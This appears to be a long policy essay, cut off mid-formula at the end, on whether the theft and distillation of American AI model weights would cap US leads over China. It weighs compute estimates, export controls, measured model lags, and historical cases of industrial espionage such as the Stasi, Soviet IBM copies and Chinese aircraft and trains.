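A national service needs far more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s in 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) About half of that computing power served around a billion users. At the same rate, a Chinese service with 500 million users would need the equivalent of about 425,000 H100s. Much of this capacity could come from existing services, if they replaced their weaker models with the stolen one. But a public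 service would make the theft easier to prove. Banerjee points out that a developer can train its model to react to a secret passphrase, and then try the passphrase on any service it suspects.

Automated AI research has no natural limit on the number of chips it can use, because more copies of a model can always try more ideas, and each idea needs chips for its experiments. OpenAI used half of its computing power, about 850,000 H100 equivalents, for research and training.

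### What China may buy

The United States banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. The last of these, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power but could move data in and out of memory quickly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the H20 may run models better than an H100, and estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. The H20 is poor at training models, but a country with stolen weights can use it to run a model that has already been trained.

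In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026).

Much the same happened with the H200. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January. Exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25 percent tariff. By May, ten Chinese companies had permission to buy, but none had received a delivery, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

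Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, enough for each company to run more than 650 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model. But Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the American government never agreed to sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

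### Rented chips and the control on weights

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s or H200s provide. Providers already over that limit have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule also covers using such chips to train models for Chinese companies.

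A threshold of 750 chips would seriously restrict training, but 750 H200s could run 50 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model. Still, a Chinese agency would be unwise to put stolen weights on rented machines. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies already avoid renting inside the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily there, and an agency with stolen American weights would have more reason to worry about that.

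The November rule also abolished an American export control on weights, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 as part of a wider set of rules on AI exports. The control would have required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless its developer had published them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce these rules, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the weights control among the parts now formally removed. A month before the November rule, China had proposed its own licence for exporting weights, with 10²⁶ calculations as one of its thresholds.

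The American control would not have stopped thieves directly, because they would not have applied for an export licence. It might have reduced theft by giving the government a say in which foreign data centres held American weights.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's estimate, made in April 2026, divides China's computing power by source.

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
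|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk author worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He had not seen the first result, but he concedes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. For smuggling alone, Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

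The ratio of American to Chinese AI computing power depends on whether rented chips count as China's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes. That ratio, roughly 7 to 1, is probably the best single estimate for chips located in the two countries. ChinaTalk's figures are fairly close, with China holding about 1.8 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, or 9 percent, without the rented chips. Counting the rented chips as China's would lower the ratio to about 5 to 1.

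The 80,000 Hours figure of 16 to 1 is much higher than these counts suggest, but the ratio may be rising. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to equal 23 million, a ratio of 26 to 1. Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough fast memory. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

### How much parity a stolen copy buys

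Premise 2 of the cap-on-leads argument is that a stolen copy restores rough parity. It does so immediately for tasks that need only one copy. If an American model can find a serious flaw in a piece of software, the stolen copy can too, and running it takes only about 15 chips. But the United States could run about seven times as many copies, so it would keep most of its advantage in work that can be divided among them.

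Even this partial parity may be brief. Suppose an American company finishes a new model every four months and China steals each one two months later. China then has the best American model half of the time. If China steals only one, it has the best American model for two months, until the next one appears, and then depends on what it can build itself.

The earlier example assumed that progress is proportional to chips, so a thief with a fifth of the leader's chips needed twenty months to build the next model, while the leader needed four. If researchers try their best ideas first, extra chips should help less and less. If progress instead grows with the square root of the number of chips, the thief would work at 45 percent of the leader's speed and need only nine months. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists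 the time it takes to reach a given capability from different starting points as an open research question.

Comparing whole countries may also overstate the American advantage, because American companies compete with each other and each has only part of the national total. If the Chinese government devoted all 1.8 million H100 equivalents in the country to one stolen model, it would have about twice as much computing power as OpenAI used for research and training in 2025.

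But this would be hard. The government would have to take chips away from services that people use every day. The chips are also of many kinds and spread across many places. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with its 2025 total soon becomes outdated.

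Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe if the United States hopes to gain a better hacking tool from its lead. The premise is much weaker if the United States hopes to automate AI research and pull further ahead, because a single theft would leave China with the same model but less capacity to use it.

### If the United States stole a Chinese model

If China held the lead instead, its shortage of chips would make its models' weights worth more to the United States than to China. Suppose a Chinese developer built the first model that could do AI research by itself, and China had enough chips to run 50,000 copies. At a ratio of 7 to 1, the United States could run 350,000 copies once it had the weights. The theft would end China's lead in models, and the United States would get more research out of the model than China did. Chinese developers also have good reason to build models that need few chips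 to run, which would let the United States run still more copies.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, so an American agency would have to rent or requisition the chips it needed. It would again face the problem of getting stolen material to the private companies able to use it.

### Whether the controls encourage theft

Chip smuggling is the best evidence that export controls might encourage the theft of model weights. Epoch AI argues that each tightening of the controls made smuggling more attractive. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during the months in 2025 when the H20 needed a licence. Demand on the black market seemed to fall when the United States lifted the restriction. If companies break the law to get chips when controls tighten, an intelligence service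 might also try harder to steal models.

Supporters of the controls worry more about what China could do with more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that H200 sales could significantly erode the American advantage. Extra chips would also let China make more use of anything it stole.

Both sides can be right. Suppose that China would need six months to match a new American model on its own without controls and eighteen months with them, but that the controls would also cut the number of copies it could run to a fifth. A theft would then save three times as much time. For uses that need only a few copies, such as hacking or distillation, the theft would be worth three times as much, so Chinese spies would have more reason to steal the model. They would have less reason to steal it for a national service, whose value rises in proportion to the number of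 copies. That theft would be worth 40 percent less, because China would gain three times as much time but run only a fifth as many copies.

However, removing the controls might not remove the motive for theft. Beijing held up the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would have added about a third to the computing power inside China. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it reportedly fears hidden vulnerabilities in American ones. So the shortage is partly China's own choice, and it could continue even if the United States allowed every sale. Theft also began before the shortage. Linwei Ding started copying Google's documents in May 2022, five months before the first controls on advanced AI chips.

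## The economics of following a rival closely

How much a theft saves China depends on how soon Chinese developers would have caught up without it. Companies in most industries learn from their rivals by legal means, and some prefer to let a rival go first.

### Why a company might choose to stay second

A follower can skip experiments that failed for the leader, if it hears about them. It buys its computing power later, when the same performance costs less. It also learns from the leader's results what is possible, which greatly helps researchers choose between many ideas. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. R1 is not a pure example of following, though, because OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of also copying its models' reasoning.

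Waiting also makes training cheaper because methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. The cost of that result therefore falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. The price of using a model of fixed ability has fallen faster and less evenly, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, according to a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI.

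Suppose a training run costs the leader $200 million and the cost halves every eight months. A follower that waits eight months saves $100 million. If the new model would have earned $10 million a month in that time, the follower gives up $80 million and does better to wait. If the model would have earned $20 million a month, the follower gives up $160 million and would have done better to go first.

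The revenue a follower gives up may be large. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. Yet companies with closed models took 96 percent of model revenue on the platform between May and September 2025. The two figures cover different periods and aren't directly comparable, but heavy use of a free model need not bring its developer much money. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry might stay unprofitable until 2030 because more than 1,100 language models compete there on price.

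The leader may also attract the best researchers and use its newest model to speed up its own work. If so, its advantage compounds, and a follower falls further behind the longer it waits. Chinese developers may have little choice but to follow, however, because they have fewer chips.

### Imitation before AI

Economists measured the cost and speed of imitation long before language models existed. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as inventing it and took about 70 percent as long.

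For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield asked 100 American companies how soon their rivals learned what they were doing. Rivals usually knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. They could learn this without spying because employees changed jobs, engineers talked to each other, and suppliers and customers passed on what they knew.

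If an American developer spent a year on a new model and a rival began imitating it on release day, the imitation would be ready about eight and a half months later, based on the 1981 average. That is close to some measurements of the Chinese lag, but probably by chance. An AI developer can start testing a rival's product within minutes of its release, and many of the basic methods are already public.

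### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Estimates for 2026 alone run from about two to eight months, partly because people convert scores into months in different ways.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, are four months behind. It also reports an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover that distance, and at the leaders' recent pace of 14 points a year it would take about seven. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains why estimates of the lag can differ. Companies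 release models at intervals, and two models rarely have the same score, so anyone measuring the lag must match a Chinese model with the American one scoring just above or just below it, or draw smooth lines through both series.

The measured gap depends even more on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only about two months behind. On a well-known public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test built by CAISI, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The private result is probably the better guide, because a developer can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that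 CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an index by the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap where CAISI shows a widening one. But according to aicentral's *A week of new models*, even DeepSeek's own report described a lag of three to six months.

Governments have looked most closely at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind by July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Barry estimates a similar lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

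All these estimates measure the lag from a model's release. A forum post titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argues that the lag was under two months in the spring of 2026 by release dates, but about six months if one counts Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using internally in February. The lag behind unreleased models matters more to a government worried about a decisive advantage, but outsiders can hardly measure it.

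The lag also changes quickly. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models only 3 percent behind on one set of tests. By 27 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which accounts for some of the difference.

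### What R1 and Kimi K3 cost

DeepSeek R1 became famous for its low cost. DeepSeek reported spending $5.576 million to train the base model, and later about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). By comparison, Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of one of Meta's Llama models at about $170 million. Using R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Some investors concluded that the world would need fewer AI chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January 2025.

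The training figures leave out DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments with alternative designs. They may still be comparable with Stanford's estimates, which also cover only the computation for training. But we can't use them to work out how much DeepSeek saved by following, because they exclude the failed experiments that a follower hopes to avoid paying for. Taboga adds that DeepSeek reported most of the savings itself and that later analyses cast doubt on them. Demand for AI chips did not fall over the next eighteen months, because people used AI more as it became cheaper.

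More demanding tests suggested that Kimi K3 was further behind the leading models than it first seemed. The day after its release in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted it with the usual estimates of a six- to twelve-month lag. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index. But in a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored about 39 percent on very hard mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind overall. By September it had slipped to ninth on the index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China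 closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Moonshot did not claim that K3 was cheap to train, but it charged half as much per token as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The saving per task was smaller than the difference in token price because K3 used many tokens, about 130 million on a set of tests for which a typical model used 63 million. Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3's average cost per task at $0.94, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 10 percent. Taboga gives a saving of 29 percent for running the whole set. Both savings are far smaller than the 27-fold price difference between R1 and o1-preview.

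K3 also shows how exposed a follower can be. Between 15 and 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell 35 percent and MiniMax's fell 17 percent, much more than those of the large American companies. Other news was also moving markets, but the pattern makes sense if investors saw K3 mainly as a threat to other followers. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all.

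### How much lag would remain without copying

If theft and distillation both stopped, Chinese developers could still read papers, hire experienced people and benefit from falling costs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a simple model in which a follower catches up by whichever route succeeds first. If the routes are independent and each has a constant monthly rate of success, the rates add, and the expected lag in months is one divided by their sum. For example, if ordinary diffusion alone would take ten months on average and distillation alone would take twenty, the expected lag with both would be 1 ÷ (1/10 + 1/20), or about 6.7 months.

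Epoch AI's average lag of seven months corresponds to a total chance of one in seven per month. The table shows how long the lag would be without theft and distillation, depending on how much of that chance comes from them today.

| Share supplied by theft and distillation | Lag without them | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 0 |
| 10 percent | 7.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 25 percent | 9.3 months | 2.3 months |
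| 50 percent | 14 months | 7 months |

Nobody has measured this share, and Commey assumes rates instead of estimating them from data. The routes are also not fully independent, since engineers who have read the relevant papers will learn more from copied answers.

The history of the lag is weak evidence of how much distillation shortens it. On an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked near ten months in December 2024 and had shrunk to between two and three and a half months by June 2026, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*. American agencies say large-scale distillation began around the time of the peak. If distillation explained the whole change, ordinary diffusion alone would leave a lag of about ten months. But Chinese developers also gained experience and chips over that period, so distillation probably explains only part of the change.

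The delay can also be estimated independently of the measured lag, from growth in computing power and improvements in methods. Suppose a Chinese developer has a fifth of its American rival's computing power and both quadruple their computing power every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. If the computation needed for a fixed result also halves every eight months, each company's effective computing power grows about elevenfold a year. The Chinese developer would then match any American model about eight months later, or between six and ten months later over the range of halving times that Ho and colleagues give. This assumes that new methods reach it immediately. If they took a year to arrive, as in Mansfield's survey, the lag would be thirteen months.

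Some Chinese models have done much better than this calculation predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation behind GPT-5, and K2.5 scored nearly as well, less than six months after GPT-5's release. Ordinary progress would have cut the computation needed by only about 40 percent in that time. Copying might explain the rest of the reduction, but so might good engineering or a poor estimate, since Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Efficiency also varies widely among American companies. By the same estimates, Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower.

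A lag of six months to a little over a year therefore seems plausible without theft or distillation. This range depends heavily on assumed numbers, and the true figure could lie outside it. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to nine months if defences against distillation hold, but names no source. Events in 2027 may not narrow the range much, because the United States restricted rented chips five weeks after Anthropic announced its new defences, and it will be hard to tell which measure caused any change.

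If ordinary diffusion would let China catch up in nine months, and today's copying cuts that to seven, copying shortens the American lead by only two months. Theft would then limit leads much less than the cap-on-leads argument supposes. A spy who could deliver every new model within two months would shorten that nine-month lead by seven months, but if ordinary diffusion took only four months, the same spy would shorten the lead by only two.

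## Whether copying keeps the copier behind

Even if theft and distillation cut the American lead to a few weeks, China would still be behind. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks it has to stay behind for as long as it distils American models. The more general lock-in claim is that relying on stolen technology keeps a country behind for three reasons:

1. Copying takes engineers and money away from original research.
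2. Each copy ties the country to the leader's designs, so it can't easily take a better path of its own.
3. Each copy arrives late, because the leader has to build something before anyone can steal it.

The rival claim is that countries learn to lead by copying. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, scholars of international relations generally assume that rising states have an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use research that richer countries have paid for. The United States, for example, took British textile technology before becoming an industrial leader itself.

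If the lock-in claim is right, theft can shorten an American lead but can't produce a Chinese one.

### Soviet computers

The best-known case for lock-in is the Soviet decision to copy IBM computers. In the 1960s Soviet institutes designed many of their own computers. The best, Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, could do about a million operations a second. But programs written for one Soviet design usually would not run on another, so good software was scarce. IBM had tackled the same problem in 1964 with System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same programs. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to work with its East European allies to copy System/360, although Lebedev objected.

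According to Glitz and Meyersson's 2016 draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, East German engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers by 1970, including a System/360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. The copies gave Soviet users a large library of IBM software. But IBM had already announced its next family, System/370, in 1970, and the Soviet bloc went on to copy that too.

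The copies arrived late and tied Soviet computing to IBM's designs, but it is less clear that copying caused the Soviet Union to fall behind. Soviet factories also made unreliable components and had little reason to please their customers. The Soviet military kept developing original computers, such as the Elbrus, and these did not catch up with the best American machines either.

### What the Stasi's files show

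East Germany provides the best measurements of what stolen technology is worth. Its security ministry, the Stasi, ran informants in Western companies, and a database of what they sent home survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the keywords on 189,725 pieces of information to match as many as possible to 16 industries. They calculated each industry's total factor productivity (how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital) in both Germanies from 1970 to 1989. They then tested whether East Germany caught up more with West Germany in an industry after its spies had sent more information about it.

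East Germany's apparent gains from Stasi espionage could be misleading if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were going to do well anyway. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that officials sent stolen information mainly to the most competitive industries. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made a separate estimate using only informants already in place in 1970, whose positions could not reflect the Stasi's later priorities. The estimated effect was about a third larger. They also checked 18 other developed countries that had not received the stolen information and found no general tendency to catch up with West Germany in the same industries, so coincidence is unlikely to explain East Germany's gains.

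Espionage brought East Germany's economy as a whole only a modest benefit. West German productivity was 3.1 times East Germany's in 1972 and 2.9 times in 1989. On the 2017 estimates, the 1989 ratio would still have been about 3.1 without espionage. Glitz and Meyersson's published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) roughly doubles the benefit, concluding that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower without espionage. Applied to the 2017 figures, that would raise the 1989 ratio to 3.3. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

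The increase probably comes from how the two versions simulate an East Germany without spies, because their estimates of the effect of a given amount of stolen information are close. In the 2017 version, a one standard deviation increase in stolen information narrowed an industry's productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points. The published figure is 7.3, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022).

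Computers and electronics, the industry the Stasi targeted most, fits the lock-in claim best. About 65 percent of the information that Glitz and Meyersson could classify in their 2016 draft concerned this industry. Yet West Germany was advancing quickly in it, and its advantage grew from 4.8 times in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the advantage would have reached 6.6 times without espionage, so theft slowed the growth of the gap but did not stop it.

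This happened even though leakage between the two countries was very one-sided. Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence of West German industrial espionage on any meaningful scale, and one Stasi general claimed that about 90 percent of Western intelligence sources in East Germany were double agents. After two decades of this, East Germany's productivity was still only about a third of West Germany's.

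### Whether theft displaced research

The abstract of the 2016 draft also reports that espionage crowded out ordinary research in East Germany. The abstracts of the 2017 and 2020 versions leave this out, but the 2017 paper still reports that East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In its simulation, the lost research cancelled about a quarter of the benefit of the theft.

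Patents are an imperfect measure of research, because an engineer who has improved a stolen design may not want to publish it. The study also looks only three years ahead at a time and ends in 1989. If copying slowly erodes a country's ability to invent, much of the damage might come later, and East Germany did not last long enough for anyone to measure it.

The historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked in the Stasi archives, thinks copying did East Germany serious damage. She argues that the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs, and that the country spent heavily on stealing technology when it should have been developing its own. Gudrais (2008), in *The Seductions of Snooping*, quotes her conclusion that a scientific establishment built on "pirated and cloned technology can never be a leader". *Out of Sight* (2008), which follows the East German spy Gerhardt Ronneberger,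 finds that the chip samples he smuggled from companies such as Toshiba and Intel did not help East Germany narrow the gap.

Glitz and Meyersson reply that the espionage programme was a success overall. Much of this disagreement arises because Glitz and Meyersson ask whether stolen technology made East Germany better off, while Macrakis asks whether it could have made the country a leader. East Germany probably was better off, but it certainly did not become a leader. However, it was a small, planned economy cut off from most world trade, so its failure doesn't show that every copier must fail.

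### Stolen aircraft designs

China has a far larger economy and more scientists than East Germany had, but it too has struggled to turn stolen plans into products as good as the originals. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* attributes this to the complexity of modern weapons. Many difficult parts of a fighter jet have to work together almost perfectly, so the paper argues that imitation no longer saves time or money.

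Their best example is the fighter engine. They explain in The Washington Post that even tiny deviations from the ideal dimensions matter, and that China had not mastered the materials and processes needed to avoid them. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they add that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. The last improvements are also the most expensive. Engineers on the F-117, the American stealth aircraft, estimated that the final 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost.

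In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey treats the same history as an example of successful theft. He points out that China stole many of the plans for the American F-35, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion, and used them to build a similar-looking fighter. But a similar shape is weak evidence of similar performance, which depends heavily on the engines, sensors and software.

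Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the Gillis' argument in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal. Events since then have weakened the argument somewhat. China has fitted its J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese engines and has begun flying another stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier. So the difficulties the Gillis described were probably more of a delay than a permanent barrier.

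Testimony published as USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* credits the improvement in Chinese weapons to sustained investment in research, better manufacturing and "a healthy dose of espionage". That combination fits poorly with the lock-in claim, in which copying and research compete for the same resources, because China was rich enough to increase both.

### High-speed trains

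High-speed rail is a clearer case of a copier that became a leader. From 2004 China ordered fast trains from Kawasaki, Siemens, Alstom and Bombardier on condition that they share technology with Chinese manufacturers. Chinese engineers adapted the designs, and the Fuxing, a train built to Chinese standards, went into service in 2017. China now has more high-speed track than all other countries combined.

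But the foreign companies agreed to transfer most of this technology, though they had to do so to enter the Chinese market. Kawasaki later complained that its Chinese partner was going beyond the licence by presenting modified Japanese designs as its own. Kawasaki had also trained Chinese engineers, which is help that a country working from stolen files would not get. The trains therefore show that a country can overtake the suppliers of its technology, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so with stolen files.

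### What a copier has to know already

In 1989 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's own research produces inventions and also teaches its staff enough to understand other people's inventions. This second benefit is called absorptive capacity. A copier that stops doing its own research gradually loses the ability to use what it steals, so it has a reason to continue.

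The Stasi data support this. Glitz and Meyersson divided industries into four groups by how far East Germany trailed West Germany. A given amount of stolen information narrowed the gap about six times as much in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the second-largest. They found no statistically clear effect in the group with the largest gap. They suggest that engineers who were nearly level with their rivals were better able to put stolen ideas into practice.

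By this measure, leading Chinese AI developers are good copiers. They already train models only months behind the best, so they would probably understand a stolen training method within days. A country with no such developers would gain much less from the same method.

Using weights takes less absorptive capacity than using a method, since any competent team with enough chips can run them. But running a model does not teach a team how to build the next one, because the weights reveal little about how the developer trained it. A team can train a stolen model further, much as Cursor further trained a Chinese open-weight model, but training a larger model from scratch still requires the developer's other knowledge. Within AI, the Gillis' argument about complexity applies best to large training runs, because they have to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks.

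Copying a leading AI model ties a developer to the leader less than copying IBM's computers tied the Soviet Union to IBM. Soviet customers came to depend on programs that ran only on IBM-compatible machines. A developer that trains on Claude's answers can use any architecture, and its customers can switch to a different model without rewriting much of their software.

### How a copier could overtake

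A country that steals models can overtake their developers only by improving the models faster than the developers do, however quickly it steals them. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Suppose a Chinese developer steals an American model two months after its completion and spends two months improving it. The American developer gains about 4.7 points in those four months. To catch up, the Chinese developer has to gain 4.7 points in two months, which is twice the American pace. If it stole the model seven months after completion and still spent two months improving it, it would need four and a half times the American pace.

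Fast theft therefore makes overtaking easier, but the copier still has to do better research than the leader, usually with fewer chips. That part of the lock-in claim seems right, but it doesn't follow that a copier can never do better research.

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher's answers is unlikely to surpass the teacher. Reinforcement learning is one way for a student to do so, because the reward can depend on whether the student's own attempt is right, which a program can check in mathematics or coding. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

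Language models have made similar gains. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions. R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent. Its base model may still have learned something from American models' answers, because many of them are on the internet.

American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5's answers. If it did, copying did not stop K3 from overtaking Fable 5 on a programming leaderboard, though K3 remained behind on broader tests.

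In reinforcement learning, though, a student that never solves a certain kind of problem has no successful attempts to learn from, which is why a copied starting point can be so useful. The method is also harder to apply when no program can check the answer. A developer can ask a stronger model to judge a research plan, for example, but the student may then inherit that model's poor judgement.

### What Chinese developers have invented

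DeepSeek is a useful test of whether copying displaces research, because American companies accuse it of copying and it has also published some of the field's most influential recent methods.

In February 2024 DeepSeek described group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute than the standard method at the time. The standard method trained a second model to predict how well each attempt would turn out. DeepSeek's method has the model try the same problem several times and rewards the attempts that beat the group's average, so it needs no second model. Nathan Lambert's team used a modified version to train Olmo 3.

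Three months later DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier text that a language model keeps in the chip's memory as it writes. In a long conversation this record can take up a lot of space. The company said its new model needed 93 percent less memory for the record than its previous model. In 2025 DeepSeek added a form of sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only the most relevant parts of a long text.

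All these methods save computing power or memory, as we would expect from a developer short of chips. They also build on American inventions, including the transformer and an earlier OpenAI method for reinforcement learning. American laboratories may have found similar methods first and kept them secret. Still, DeepSeek's work is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying leaves developers no capacity for research. Chinese developers might have invented more if they had copied less, but there is no obvious sign of this.

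### A stolen model that can do research

The Soviet Union needed engineers who understood IBM's machines well enough to build the next generation, because a stolen computer could not design its successor. A stolen model that could do AI research would supply much of this absorptive capacity itself, since it could explain unfamiliar methods, write training code and work out why an experiment had failed.

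The stolen model might even output some of its developer's secrets if the developer had trained it on internal documents. Such a model would remove much of the delay that lock-in depends on, because its new owner could make progress without waiting for the next theft.

However, the leader would already be using the same model, and a thief short of chips could run fewer copies of it. A country with plenty of chips and few AI researchers would therefore gain the most from stealing it. China has many excellent researchers but too few chips, so it would gain less from a model that supplied research skill.

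## How a one-sided limit changes the incentive to race

Even if China could overtake the United States, trying would be expensive and dangerous, so its government would have to decide whether winning was worth it. The American government faces the same decision. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a version of the argument that leads are capped, but treats it as inconclusive because developers may learn to prevent cyberattacks. A simple model can show how the benefit of racing changes if only one country can steal from the other.

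### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented. They show how the argument works and are not estimates.

Suppose that whichever country wins the race would lead for 12 months if nobody stole its model, and that a theft ends the lead at once. The loser's spies are as likely to succeed in one month as in the next, and on average they need *w* months. The lead then lasts until the theft or for 12 months, whichever is shorter, and its expected length in months is

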